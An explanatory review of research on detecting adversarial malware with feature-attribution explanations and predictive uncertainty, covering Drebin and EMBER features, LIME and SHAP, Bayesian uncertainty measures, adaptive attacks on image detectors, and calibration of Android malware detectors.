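# Using explanations and predictive uncertainty to detect adversarial malware

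## How malware classifiers are evaded, explained and asked for their uncertainty

A malware classifier is a program that reads a file and estimates whether it is malicious. A learning algorithm builds the classifier by finding statistical patterns that separate benign from malicious files in a large labelled collection. The classifier can catch malware that nobody has catalogued, but an attacker can evade it by altering a malicious file until the classifier calls it benign, while keeping the file harmful. The altered file is called an adversarial malware example. Ordinary malware means malicious files that nobody altered to fool the classifier under test.

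Researchers have proposed two signs that might reveal an adversarial malware example: the classifier's decision on it has no sensible explanation, or the classifier is less certain about it than about other files.

### From a file to a score

Most classifiers in this literature rely on static analysis, which examines a file's contents without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file in an isolated environment and records its behaviour. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues, 2024) surveys both. Either way, a program first converts each file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that the learning algorithm can use. The feature space is the set of possible vectors, and the problem space is the set of real files, which must still run after any change.

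*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), a detector for Android apps, has the simplest scheme. It extracts eight sets of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, where the app declares the hardware it needs, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system messages that trigger it. The other four come from the disassembled code and cover calls to functions that Android protects with permissions, the permissions those calls actually use, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses. Each distinct string in the whole collection of apps gets its own position in the vector, which had about 545,000 positions in the paper's data. An app's vector has a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 everywhere else. For example, an app that sends text messages to premium numbers will have a 1 for the permission SEND_SMS, a 1 for telephone hardware,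 and hundreds of thousands of zeros.

Drebin's prediction is a sum. The learning algorithm, a linear support vector machine, gives each string $s$ a weight $w_s$, and the score of an app $x$ is

$$f(x)=\sum_{s\in x} w_s .$$

Drebin labels the app malicious if the score exceeds a threshold. In an evaluation on 123,453 apps and 5,560 malware samples, it detected 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign apps.

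For Windows, the usual starting point is EMBER, a dataset and feature format. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released eight groups of features from 1.1 million Windows executables. Five groups come from parsing the file: general information such as its size, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, and section properties. The other three are statistics over its raw bytes and readable strings. There are too many function names to give each its own position, so a fixed formula, called a hash, assigns every library-and-function name to one of 1,024 positions, and unrelated names can share a position. The eight groups together formed a vector of 2,351 numbers, which grew to 2,381 in the second version. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) introduced the third version, with 2,568.

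Anderson and Roth's baseline classifier adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0.871, it caught about 93% of the malware and flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign files. At a false-positive rate just under 1%, it caught more than 98% of the malware. They warned that the dataset is relatively easy to classify because they kept only malicious files that more than 40 antivirus products had flagged and benign files that none had. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still describes EMBER as a widely used benchmark and uses a classifier from the 2018 data.

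The newer EMBER2024 dataset has 3.2 million files in six formats, including a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal missed at first. These files do not count as adversarial malware examples here, because they were not necessarily altered to evade the classifier that a researcher later tests on them.

### What an attacker can change

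Formally, an attack is a search in feature space. Given the vector $x$ of a malicious file, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that the classifier labels $x+\delta$ benign. Some limits on $\delta$ are easy to write down. In a Drebin vector, for instance, researchers often allow only changes from 0 to 1, since deleting a feature could break the malware.

However, an attacker needs a working file, not only a vector, and *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the obstacles to producing one. The conversion from file to vector is not reversible, because several files can share one vector and many vectors correspond to no working program. An altered file must also meet four kinds of constraint: the attacker must be able to make the change automatically, the file must keep its malicious function, it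 must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine preprocessing, such as a tool that strips out unused code.

Meeting these constraints has side effects that the attacker does not fully control. Adding one function call to an app can require valid parameters and further imports, each of which may switch on other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as $\eta$, so the modified file has the feature vector $x+\delta+\eta$. The side effects can raise or lower the score. A successful change to the vector is thus necessary but not sufficient for a successful change to the file.

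This affects how much we can learn from an experiment on vectors. An attacker who edits vectors freely can produce combinations of feature values that no real file could have, which makes the attack look stronger than it is. These combinations may also look unusual to a detector, which makes detection look easier than it is. There is no general way to know in advance which error will be larger.

Experiments also differ in how much the attacker knows. Pierazzi and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge, meaning the attacker knows the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the learned weights. Other researchers give the attacker only the list of features, or use a transfer attack, which is built against one model and tried on another. The hardest attacker to detect with a warning sign is an adaptive one, who knows the sign and tries not to trigger it.

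Pierazzi and colleagues also varied how far the attack moved an app's score. In the low-confidence setting, the altered app only just crossed to the benign side of Drebin's threshold, while in the high-confidence setting its score had to match those of typical benign apps. Using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps, they evaded Drebin in both settings with every malicious app that their software could alter without a technical error. So an attacker need not stop at the threshold, where one would expect a classifier to be least sure.

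### LIME and SHAP

Feature attribution gives each input feature a signed weight for its contribution to one prediction. Drebin's score is already a sum of feature weights, so it needs no separate attribution method. Arp and colleagues select the features with the largest weights and describe them using sentence templates, such as "App uses hardware feature camera." Neural networks and large sets of decision trees don't provide these weights directly, so researchers approximate them.

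LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model around a single prediction. It makes many variants of the input by switching random features off and records the classifier's output for each variant. Then it fits a linear model $g$ to those outputs, counting variants close to the original more heavily. In symbols, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

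$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on variant $z$, $z'$ is the list of features that are on or off in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks with distance from the original $x$. A cap on the number of features keeps the explanation short. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

Because the variants are random, two runs on the same file can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation adds its own uncertainty. Some of the difference between two files' explanations may therefore be noise from the method.

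SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It starts from a base value, the average output when no feature is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Since the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. For a set $F$ of features, the attribution of feature $i$ is

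$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

A classifier with two features, A and B, might output 0.2 when neither is known, 0.3 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A adds 0.1 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, so its attribution is the average, 0.3. B's attribution, calculated the same way, is 0.4. The base value of 0.2 plus the two attributions equals the actual output, 0.9.

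That last equality holds in general, and Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy. They also require that a feature missing from the input get no credit, and that a feature never lose credit when a change to the model increases its contribution. They proved that only the Shapley formula meets all three conditions. LIME weights the variants by a rule of thumb, and its attributions can violate the first or third condition.

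*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof makes the formula unique only after someone has fixed $v$, that is, decided what the output should be when some features are unknown. With a linear model and independent features, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, its weight times its difference from its average. If a permission has weight 0.8 and 5% of the comparison apps request it, an app that requests it gets an attribution of 0.76. If half of them request it, the same app and model give 0.40. Exact calculation is infeasible for thousands of features because the number of subsets doubles with each one, so SHAP values for large models usually come from sampling or from shortcuts for particular types of model.

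### Three meanings of "unexplainable"

The claim that an evasive decision cannot be explained could mean three things, and they call for different measurements.

It could mean **poor local fit**, where no simple model reproduces the classifier's behaviour near the file. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggested estimating the fit on the random variants LIME generates, which a defender can do for any incoming file. SHAP's additivity cannot be used this way, because exact SHAP values add up to the output for every file. Poor local fit also cannot reveal an attack on a linear classifier such as Drebin, because a linear local model with enough features fits it perfectly everywhere, including at an adversarial malware example.

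It could instead mean **missed alterations**, where the explanation does not point to the features that the attacker changed. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, expect the attacker's changes to appear among the features that the explanation marks as pushing towards "benign", because those changes are the only difference between the original and the evasive vector. Checking this requires knowing what changed, which is possible for a researcher who made the changes but not for a defender who receives an unfamiliar file. Missed alterations can therefore help to diagnose an attack in the laboratory, but cannot directly serve as an alarm. A mismatch is also ambiguous because, as Amich and Eshete note, the explanation method may itself be inaccurate or unstable.

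The remaining possibility is that the explanation gives **senseless reasons**, which may be accurate but which an analyst cannot understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow an explanation in which hundreds or thousands of features matter. EMBER's hashing makes explanations even harder to understand, because a large weight on one hashed position may refer to any of several function names.

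Classifiers can also make predictions for senseless reasons when there is no attacker. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of unseen posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. A detector that flagged every senseless reason would have flagged many correct predictions here.

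Some evasions could plausibly get past all three. Suppose the classifier is linear and an attacker adds many common, harmless features to a malicious app. The local model fits, the explanation lists exactly the added features, and an analyst reads that the app looks benign because it contains components found in benign apps.

### Uncertainty from noise and from missing data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlap in the data. If two files have the same feature vector and one is benign while the other is malicious, more examples with those features will not settle the label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) write in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* that it should be low where training examples are dense and high where they are sparse. The case for using uncertainty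 against evasion rests mainly on the epistemic kind.

An ordinary neural network already outputs a probability, and it is tempting to treat 0.99 as near-certainty. Whether that is justified depends on calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A malware classifier is well calibrated if, for every value $q$,

$$\Pr(\text{malicious}\mid \text{output}=q)=q .$$

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the files it scores at 0.8 should be malicious. Li and colleagues stress that calibration differs from accuracy. A classifier that labels files correctly but gives them all scores near 0.5 is accurate but badly calibrated. If half the files in a collection are malicious, a classifier that scores every file at 0.5 is calibrated, even though its scores can't distinguish malicious files from benign ones.

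Calibration also depends on the files a classifier receives. An output of 0.01 is calibrated if one in a hundred files that receive it is malicious. Once attackers send in a batch of adversarial malware examples that also receive 0.01, the malicious share of those files rises and the output is too low.

### Ten models and two measures

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers compare several models that fit the training data about equally well. The models' predictions should agree where training data were plentiful but can differ where data were missing. In Bayesian terms, the posterior is the probability distribution of a network's weights given the training data. Researchers cannot compute it exactly for a large network, so they use several approximations.

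- **Monte Carlo dropout** takes one trained network and repeats the prediction with random units switched off each time. The spread of the answers stands in for the spread of the posterior. It needs only one round of training.
- **Variational inference** replaces each fixed weight with a simple distribution, usually a bell curve with a learned mean and width. Each prediction draws a fresh set of weights.
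- **Deep ensembles** train several networks from different random starts and average their predictions. Training costs grow with the number of networks. Stein variational gradient descent is a relative that trains the networks together and pushes them apart.

Ten predictions per file is a common choice, both for Li and colleagues and for Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*. Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the probabilities of "malicious" from $n$ models and $\bar p$ their average. The entropy of a single probability is

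$$H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2\approx0.693$, at $p=0.5$. Two measures follow from it:

$$\text{predictive entropy}=H(\bar p),\qquad \text{mutual information}=H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i).$$

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction is split, whatever the cause. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, so it measures how much the models disagree. Doan and colleagues interpret it as how much one would expect to learn about the model's weights from the file's true label. Mutual information requires several predictions, while predictive entropy can also be computed for a single network.

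Three cases with ten models show how the measures behave.

| Outputs of the ten models | Average output | Predictive entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Five 0.99, five 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| All 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Mutual information distinguishes the top two rows, but predictive entropy does not. In the first row, every model is undecided, which suggests overlap in the data. In the second, each model is confident but half of them disagree with the other half, which suggests missing data.

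Suppose the file in the bottom row is malicious. All ten models are then confidently wrong, and neither measure gives any warning. Either measure works only if an attack that fools the classifier leaves at least some of the models undecided or unconvinced. That may happen when the attacker worked against one network and the defender consults ten others. But if all ten learned from the same files and features, they may well make the same mistakes, and an attacker who knows about all ten can target their average prediction.

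### The two hypotheses and what would test them

The explanation hypothesis is that when a classifier calls an adversarial malware example benign, feature attribution fails to account for the decision in at least one of the three senses. The uncertainty hypothesis is that the classifier is less certain about adversarial malware examples than about benign files or ordinary malware.

Doan and colleagues support the uncertainty hypothesis by arguing that attackers look for the smallest alteration that flips the classifier's decision and can only make alterations that keep the malware working, so the altered files should end up in regions with little training data. Both steps are open to doubt. The high-confidence attack of Pierazzi and colleagues alters files well beyond the minimum needed to flip the decision, and adding features that are common in benign apps could move a file towards a region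 with plenty of training data. After testing 24 Android detectors, Li and colleagues concluded that predictive uncertainty is not effective for detecting adversarial malware examples.

Each hypothesis needs two comparisons. The first is between adversarial malware examples and benign files, because a defender has to pick out the adversarial examples from the many benign files that the classifier has also labeled benign. The second is between adversarial examples and ordinary malware, to show that the signal is related to the alteration. If classifiers were simply less certain about all malware than about benign software, the first comparison would look like a success even though the attack had added no uncertainty. Conversely, classifiers could be far less certain about adversarial examples than about ordinary malware, but no less certain than they are about the average benign file, in which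 case an alarm based on uncertainty would be useless.

The usual measure for such comparisons is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A perfect signal gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If three adversarial malware examples have uncertainties of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.05, and three benign files have 0.40, 0.10 and 0.02, the adversarial file has the higher uncertainty in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67.

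An AUC below 0.5 means that adversarial inputs usually receive lower uncertainty than benign ones. In one of Doan and colleagues' tests, with an attack on feature vectors, the predictive entropy of a single network had an AUC of about 0.14, so the network was more certain about the adversarial vector than about the benign file in roughly 86% of pairs. A defender could treat unusual certainty as suspicious instead, but a different attack, or one that stops closer to the decision boundary, may produce the opposite pattern, and the defender does not know beforehand which to expect.

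A detector with a high AUC can still be a poor alarm, because AUC covers every threshold, including many that would flag far too many benign files. If the scores of adversarial and benign files follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches half of the adversarial files at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and only about 22% at 0.1%.

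## Dropout uncertainty on adversarial images

The idea of detecting attacks through uncertainty comes from image classification. An adversarial image is a picture altered so slightly that a person would still label it correctly, although a neural network labels it wrongly. Most early attempts to make networks label such images correctly failed, so by 2017 several groups were trying to detect the images instead.

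### Images off the manifold

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that natural images lie on the data manifold, a thin region of the space of possible pixel values. An alteration that means nothing to a person should push an image off the manifold, where the network had no training data. Doan and colleagues make the same kind of argument about altered malware.

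The detector combined two measurements. The first was uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout. If $y_t$ is the list of class probabilities from the $t$-th of $T=50$ random passes, the statistic is

$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t\rVert^2-\Bigl\lVert\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}y_t\Bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

which is the variance of each class probability, added up over the classes. It is zero whenever all the passes agree. With two classes, five passes at 0.99 and five at 0.01 give 0.48, while ten passes at 0.5 give 0.

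The second measurement was a density estimate, which scores how close the image lies to training images of the class that the network predicted:

$$K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_c}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $X_c$ is the set of training images of the predicted class $c$, $\phi$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. Feinman and colleagues expected density to help detect images far from the predicted class, and uncertainty to help detect those close to it.

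They tested the detector on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and house numbers (SVHN). They used four attacks and altered only test images that the network had labelled correctly. For each adversarial image, they also made a noisy one with a random change of similar size, and the detector had to separate the adversarial images from both the normal and the noisy ones. The combined detector had an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. It was a logistic regression trained on examples of the same four attacks, so these figures do not show how well it would handle an unfamiliar one.

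Feinman and colleagues ran one of the attacks in two versions, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued well past the decision boundary. The table gives the share of images with higher uncertainty than the unaltered originals, and the share with lower density.

| Attack | MNIST: uncertainty rose | MNIST: density fell | CIFAR-10: uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10: density fell |
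|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Many steps, stops at the boundary | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Many steps, continues past the boundary | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |

When the attack continued past the boundary on CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for only 4% of the images, so a detector that flags only high uncertainty would have missed most of them. The combined detector still had an AUC of 0.954 against this attack. Either density accounted for nearly all of the detection, or the regression had learned to treat low uncertainty as a sign of an attack. Pierazzi and colleagues' high-confidence attack on Android apps also goes well past the boundary.

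*Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) tested four kinds of Bayesian network, including one with dropout, using only MNIST and a single-step attack. The networks mislabelled many of the altered digits, but predictive entropy and mutual information both rose with the strength of the attack. The same thing happened when the attack was built against a separate, ordinary network. But random noise raised uncertainty in much the same way, so a detector based on uncertainty might also flag harmless images of poor quality. Rawat and colleagues plotted the results but did not measure how well a detector would perform.

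### Entropy, mutual information and gaps

In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) argued that mutual information should detect adversarial images better than predictive entropy, because predictive entropy is also high for harmless ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

To check this, Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits. Averaging the pixels superimposed the two digits, creating images unlike anything in the training data. They also averaged the digits' compressed codes from a second network, which produced realistic but ambiguous digits. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, while mutual information was high mainly for the unrealistic ones. They also showed that the variance used by Feinman and colleagues is, up to a constant, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information,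 which may explain why it worked so well.

This advantage is limited because mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. An attack that makes the average prediction nearly certain therefore forces both measures down.

Smith and Gal found a further weakness in dropout itself. They drew a two-dimensional map of possible digit images and computed the network's uncertainty at each point. Far from the training data, the map had holes where the images were nonsense but the network was confident. They attributed this to dropout covering only the area around one good solution, while the true posterior covers many. Combining several dropout networks with different random starts filled some of the holes.

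They then tried a more realistic task, classifying photographs of cats and dogs. Against attacks that used many steps, predictive entropy had an AUC between 0.04 and 0.07, meaning that adversarial images almost always had lower entropy than non-adversarial ones. Mutual information had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.73. These figures are unreliable. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that the code cropped the noisy images incorrectly, leaked information between test images, and applied the final conversion to probabilities twice. After they fixed these errors, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. The theoretical argument for mutual information still stands, but this experiment no longer supports it.

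In *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*, Däubener and Fischer (2020) also got weak results, without using dropout. They compared two ways of training a network whose weights are random. Standard variational inference trains every draw of the weights to give the right answer. Their alternative trains only the average prediction to be right, which leaves individual draws freer to disagree. The attack tried only to cause a wrong label and used only one draw of the weights at a time. The table shows the AUC for separating adversarial images from test images, averaged over ten training runs. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

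| Dataset | Measure | Variational inference | Alternative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Variance | 0.624 | 0.734 |
| MNIST | Predictive entropy | 0.697 | 0.742 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variance | 0.344 | 0.509 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Predictive entropy | 0.348 | 0.537 |

On Fashion-MNIST, dropout uncertainty from one network detected adversarial images little better than guessing, and the other network did worse. Yet the same networks' uncertainty was good at detecting pictures of letters, which were not in the training data, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98 for the MNIST networks and 0.76 to 0.88 for the Fashion-MNIST ones. Dropout uncertainty could therefore pick out unfamiliar images but still miss many adversarial ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks reliably push images into regions where the network is uncertain.

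### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the experiments described so far involved an adaptive attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Feinman and colleagues' measurements, and found that an attacker who knew the detector could evade all ten.

The dropout detector performed best. With a threshold that flagged fewer than 1% of natural MNIST images, it caught 96% of the images from two older attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not adapted to the detector, it caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner first adapted the attack to the detector, it still caught 60%, which could have been mistaken for robustness. A better adaptation evaded it 98% of the time. Attackers who knew the type of detector but did not have the trained network succeeded about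 90% of the time on MNIST.

Evading detection required larger alterations to the images. On MNIST, the average size of the alteration rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where a person would notice it. On CIFAR-10 it grew fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only defence they had tested that was "not completely broken", and considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

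The density estimate did worse. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals. Feinman and colleagues had seen density fall for 92% of images, but they used a version of the attack that limited the number of altered pixels, whereas Carlini and Wagner's limited the overall size of the change.

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched for inputs that a classifier gets wrong with high confidence and no more uncertainty than it had about the original. They used spam emails and four two-class image tasks, but no malware. They found such inputs for a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the training data. A Bayesian neural network that they had not used in the attack also mislabelled many of these inputs, often with high confidence and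 low uncertainty. Checking inputs with a different Bayesian model is therefore not a dependable safeguard, although the tasks were small and the Gaussian process had learned from only 750 examples.

Feng and colleagues ran the broadest of these re-tests. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and approximated the posterior in four ways, including Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is the most exact but too slow for large networks. Half the test images were clean and half adversarial. The researchers discarded the most uncertain images, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged that accuracy over discard rates from 0 to 99%. If the network labels every clean image correctly and every adversarial image wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random discarding scores 50%, and a detector that always discards the clean images first scores 12.5%.

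On CIFAR-10, an attack aimed only at producing a wrong label lowered the scores to between 20% and 23%. The networks' predictions were less uncertain on the adversarial images than on the clean ones, even though the attack did not target uncertainty. Targeting uncertainty as well made little further difference. On the other two datasets, nearly all the scores against these attacks were also below 50%. The exception was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, which scored 63% against the simpler attack and 60% against the one that also targeted uncertainty, better than chance but far too low for a usable detector.

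The same networks scored between 62% and 89% against a single-step attack, the type that produced Rawat and colleagues' encouraging results. Attack strength probably also explains why Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker did so badly against dropout. Their attack looked for the smallest change that would alter the classification, so it stopped just past the decision boundary, while Feng and colleagues' attack changed the image up to a fixed limit.

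Some researchers have moved away from the uncertainty of the final prediction. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) compares the distributions of several hidden layers' outputs for natural and adversarial images. It reports strong detection, even of high-confidence attacks and attacks customised against the detector. Feng and colleagues did not include it among the four papers whose claims they re-examined. As of 2024, the evidence indicated that uncertainty in the final prediction can expose weak attacks and those that stop near the decision boundary, but that stronger attacks usually leave it low.

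### What changes with malware

Some differences between images and malware favour the defender. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a Drebin feature is either 0 or 1, so an attacker has less control over where an altered app lands in feature space. The app must also still run, and the side-effect features that come with a working change may raise the uncertainty again.

Another difference favours the attacker. On images, the dropout detector helped mainly by forcing attackers to make larger, more visible alterations. This constraint has no direct equivalent in malware, because an app can contain many extra harmless components without looking odd to its user.

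The number of classes also affects predictive entropy. Suppose an attack reduces the probability of the correct class to 0.01. With ten classes, the classifier could spread the remaining 0.99 evenly over the nine wrong ones, which gives a predictive entropy of 2.23 out of a possible 2.30. With two classes, all of it must go to "benign", and predictive entropy is only 0.056 out of a possible 0.693. A two-class malware classifier that gives "malicious" a probability near zero therefore always has low predictive entropy.

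An early experiment on malware had poor results. In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) trained a Gaussian process to classify PDF files, using 439,563 files with 1,223 binary features each. They rejected any file for which the model's output or uncertainty fell outside the usual range for unaltered data. This rule rejected 11% of the unaltered vectors and between 0% and 10.6% of the altered ones, depending on the attack, so it rejected unaltered vectors at a higher rate than altered ones. Most of the attacks rarely changed the classifier's decision, and several shifted features by fractions such as 0.001, which is impossible in a real file. But the rule also rejected none of the vectors altered by the most effective attack, which left about a third of them with the wrong label.

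## Six calibration methods on Android malware

Li and colleagues report the main negative result for malware. They built 24 Android detectors and checked the detectors' probabilities on familiar data, on apps from another source, on apps from later years, and under attack. Readers can therefore compare an attack with distribution shift that nobody caused deliberately.

### The detectors and methods

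The 24 detectors pair each of four neural networks with each of six ways of producing a probability. DeepDrebin passes Drebin's binary features through two hidden layers. MultimodalNN has five branches, one each for the manifest, text strings, system function calls and two kinds of machine instruction, and a further network combines their outputs. DeepDroid reads an app's instructions in order, and Droidetec reads its function calls in order. Both truncate very long sequences because memory is limited.

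The simplest of the six methods uses the network's output unchanged. Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and a deep ensemble each average ten predictions, while a weighted ensemble gives some of its ten networks more influence than others. The remaining method, temperature scaling, adjusts the output of a finished network. If $a$ is the number that the network computes just before converting it to a probability, temperature scaling uses

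$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a/T}},$$

where $T$ comes from fitting the probabilities to held-out data. A $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5. With $a=4$, for example, $p$ is 0.98 at $T=1$ and 0.88 at $T=2$. Since no probability ever crosses 0.5, the labels and the accuracy stay the same.

In most of the experiments, Li and colleagues trained the detectors on 60% of the Drebin collection (5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps) and tested them on another 20%. They counted an app as malicious if at least four of VirusTotal's scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. They note that this common rule still lacks a theoretical justification.

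### Why the measures need balancing

Three of the measures require the true labels. The log-loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If $y_i$ is 1 for a malicious app and 0 for a benign one, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of "malicious", it is

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

The Brier score is the average of $(y_i-p_i)^2$. The expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins, compares the share of malware in each bin with the average prediction there, and averages the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of apps in the bin. Lower values are better for all three metrics.

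About 88% of the test apps are benign, so good predictions on benign apps can hide bad ones on malware. Li and colleagues therefore also averaged the log-loss of the two classes with equal weight, and did the same with the Brier score. The uncalibrated DeepDrebin had a log-loss of 0.100 on the whole test set and a balanced log-loss of 0.329. Its log-loss was about 0.63 on malware and only about 0.03 on benign apps.

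The unweighted calibration error gives all five bins equal weight, however many apps they contain. Nearly all the apps fall into the lowest or highest bin, so the few in the middle three can dominate the result. That may be why an ensemble raised DeepDrebin's unweighted calibration error from 0.104 to 0.160 even though it lowered the log-loss.

A defender who receives a new app has no label for it, so Li and colleagues also used three measures computed from the predictions alone: predictive entropy, the standard deviation of the models' outputs, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's prediction and the combined one. The last is algebraically the same as mutual information. On 2,000 randomly chosen apps, all three were closely related, so Li and colleagues reported only entropy from then on.

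### Familiar apps and apps from another source

On the Drebin test set, all 24 detectors were more than 98% accurate. Li and colleagues then tested the same detectors on 12,383 malicious and 340 benign apps from VirusShare, a malware repository. The table shows the results for DeepDrebin.

| Method | Drebin accuracy | Drebin log-loss | VirusShare accuracy | VirusShare log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
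| None | 99.28% | 0.100 | 63.96% | 5.52 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.28% | 0.052 | 63.96% | 1.65 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.32% | 0.033 | 74.39% | 1.48 |
| Variational inference | 98.88% | 0.054 | 82.69% | 0.64 |
| Deep ensemble | 99.37% | 0.063 | 61.76% | 3.43 |
| Weighted ensemble | 99.36% | 0.058 | 59.49% | 3.08 |

Variational inference was slightly less accurate than no calibration on familiar apps, but much more accurate on VirusShare. The balanced accuracies imply that variational DeepDrebin caught about 82% of the VirusShare malware and the uncalibrated version about 63%, while both wrongly flagged about 8% of the benign apps. The improvement therefore did not come from simply calling more apps malicious, which would also have raised accuracy because 97% of the VirusShare apps are malicious. The 8% is based on only 340 benign apps, but it is far higher than the 0.3% to 0.8% that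 these two versions flagged on the Drebin test set.

Variational DeepDrebin was also the only one of the 24 detectors with a lower log-loss on VirusShare than a detector that always outputs a probability of 0.5. But the variational method reduced MultimodalNN's accuracy on VirusShare from 69% to 58%.

Li and colleagues then used uncertainty as a defender might, discarding predictions with high entropy and measuring accuracy on the rest. This barely helped the uncalibrated networks, which gave many VirusShare apps an entropy of zero. It helped more with dropout or variational inference on DeepDrebin. Ensembles gave some improvement on the other three networks, mainly among predictions with an entropy below 0.3.

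### Apps from later years

To study change over time, Li and colleagues trained new detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. The 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps came from the AndroZoo collection. Accuracy fell and log-loss rose as the apps got newer. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in Android's functions and in the apps that use them. Ensembles helped for the first several months, but then their advantage faded.

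MultimodalNN with variational inference performed best, with a balanced accuracy of about 80%, but it was often uncertain when it was right. Among its low-entropy predictions, it classified most benign apps correctly but not the malicious ones. A defender who discarded its uncertain predictions would have lost some correct detections, so passing the apps it was uncertain about to an analyst would make more sense.

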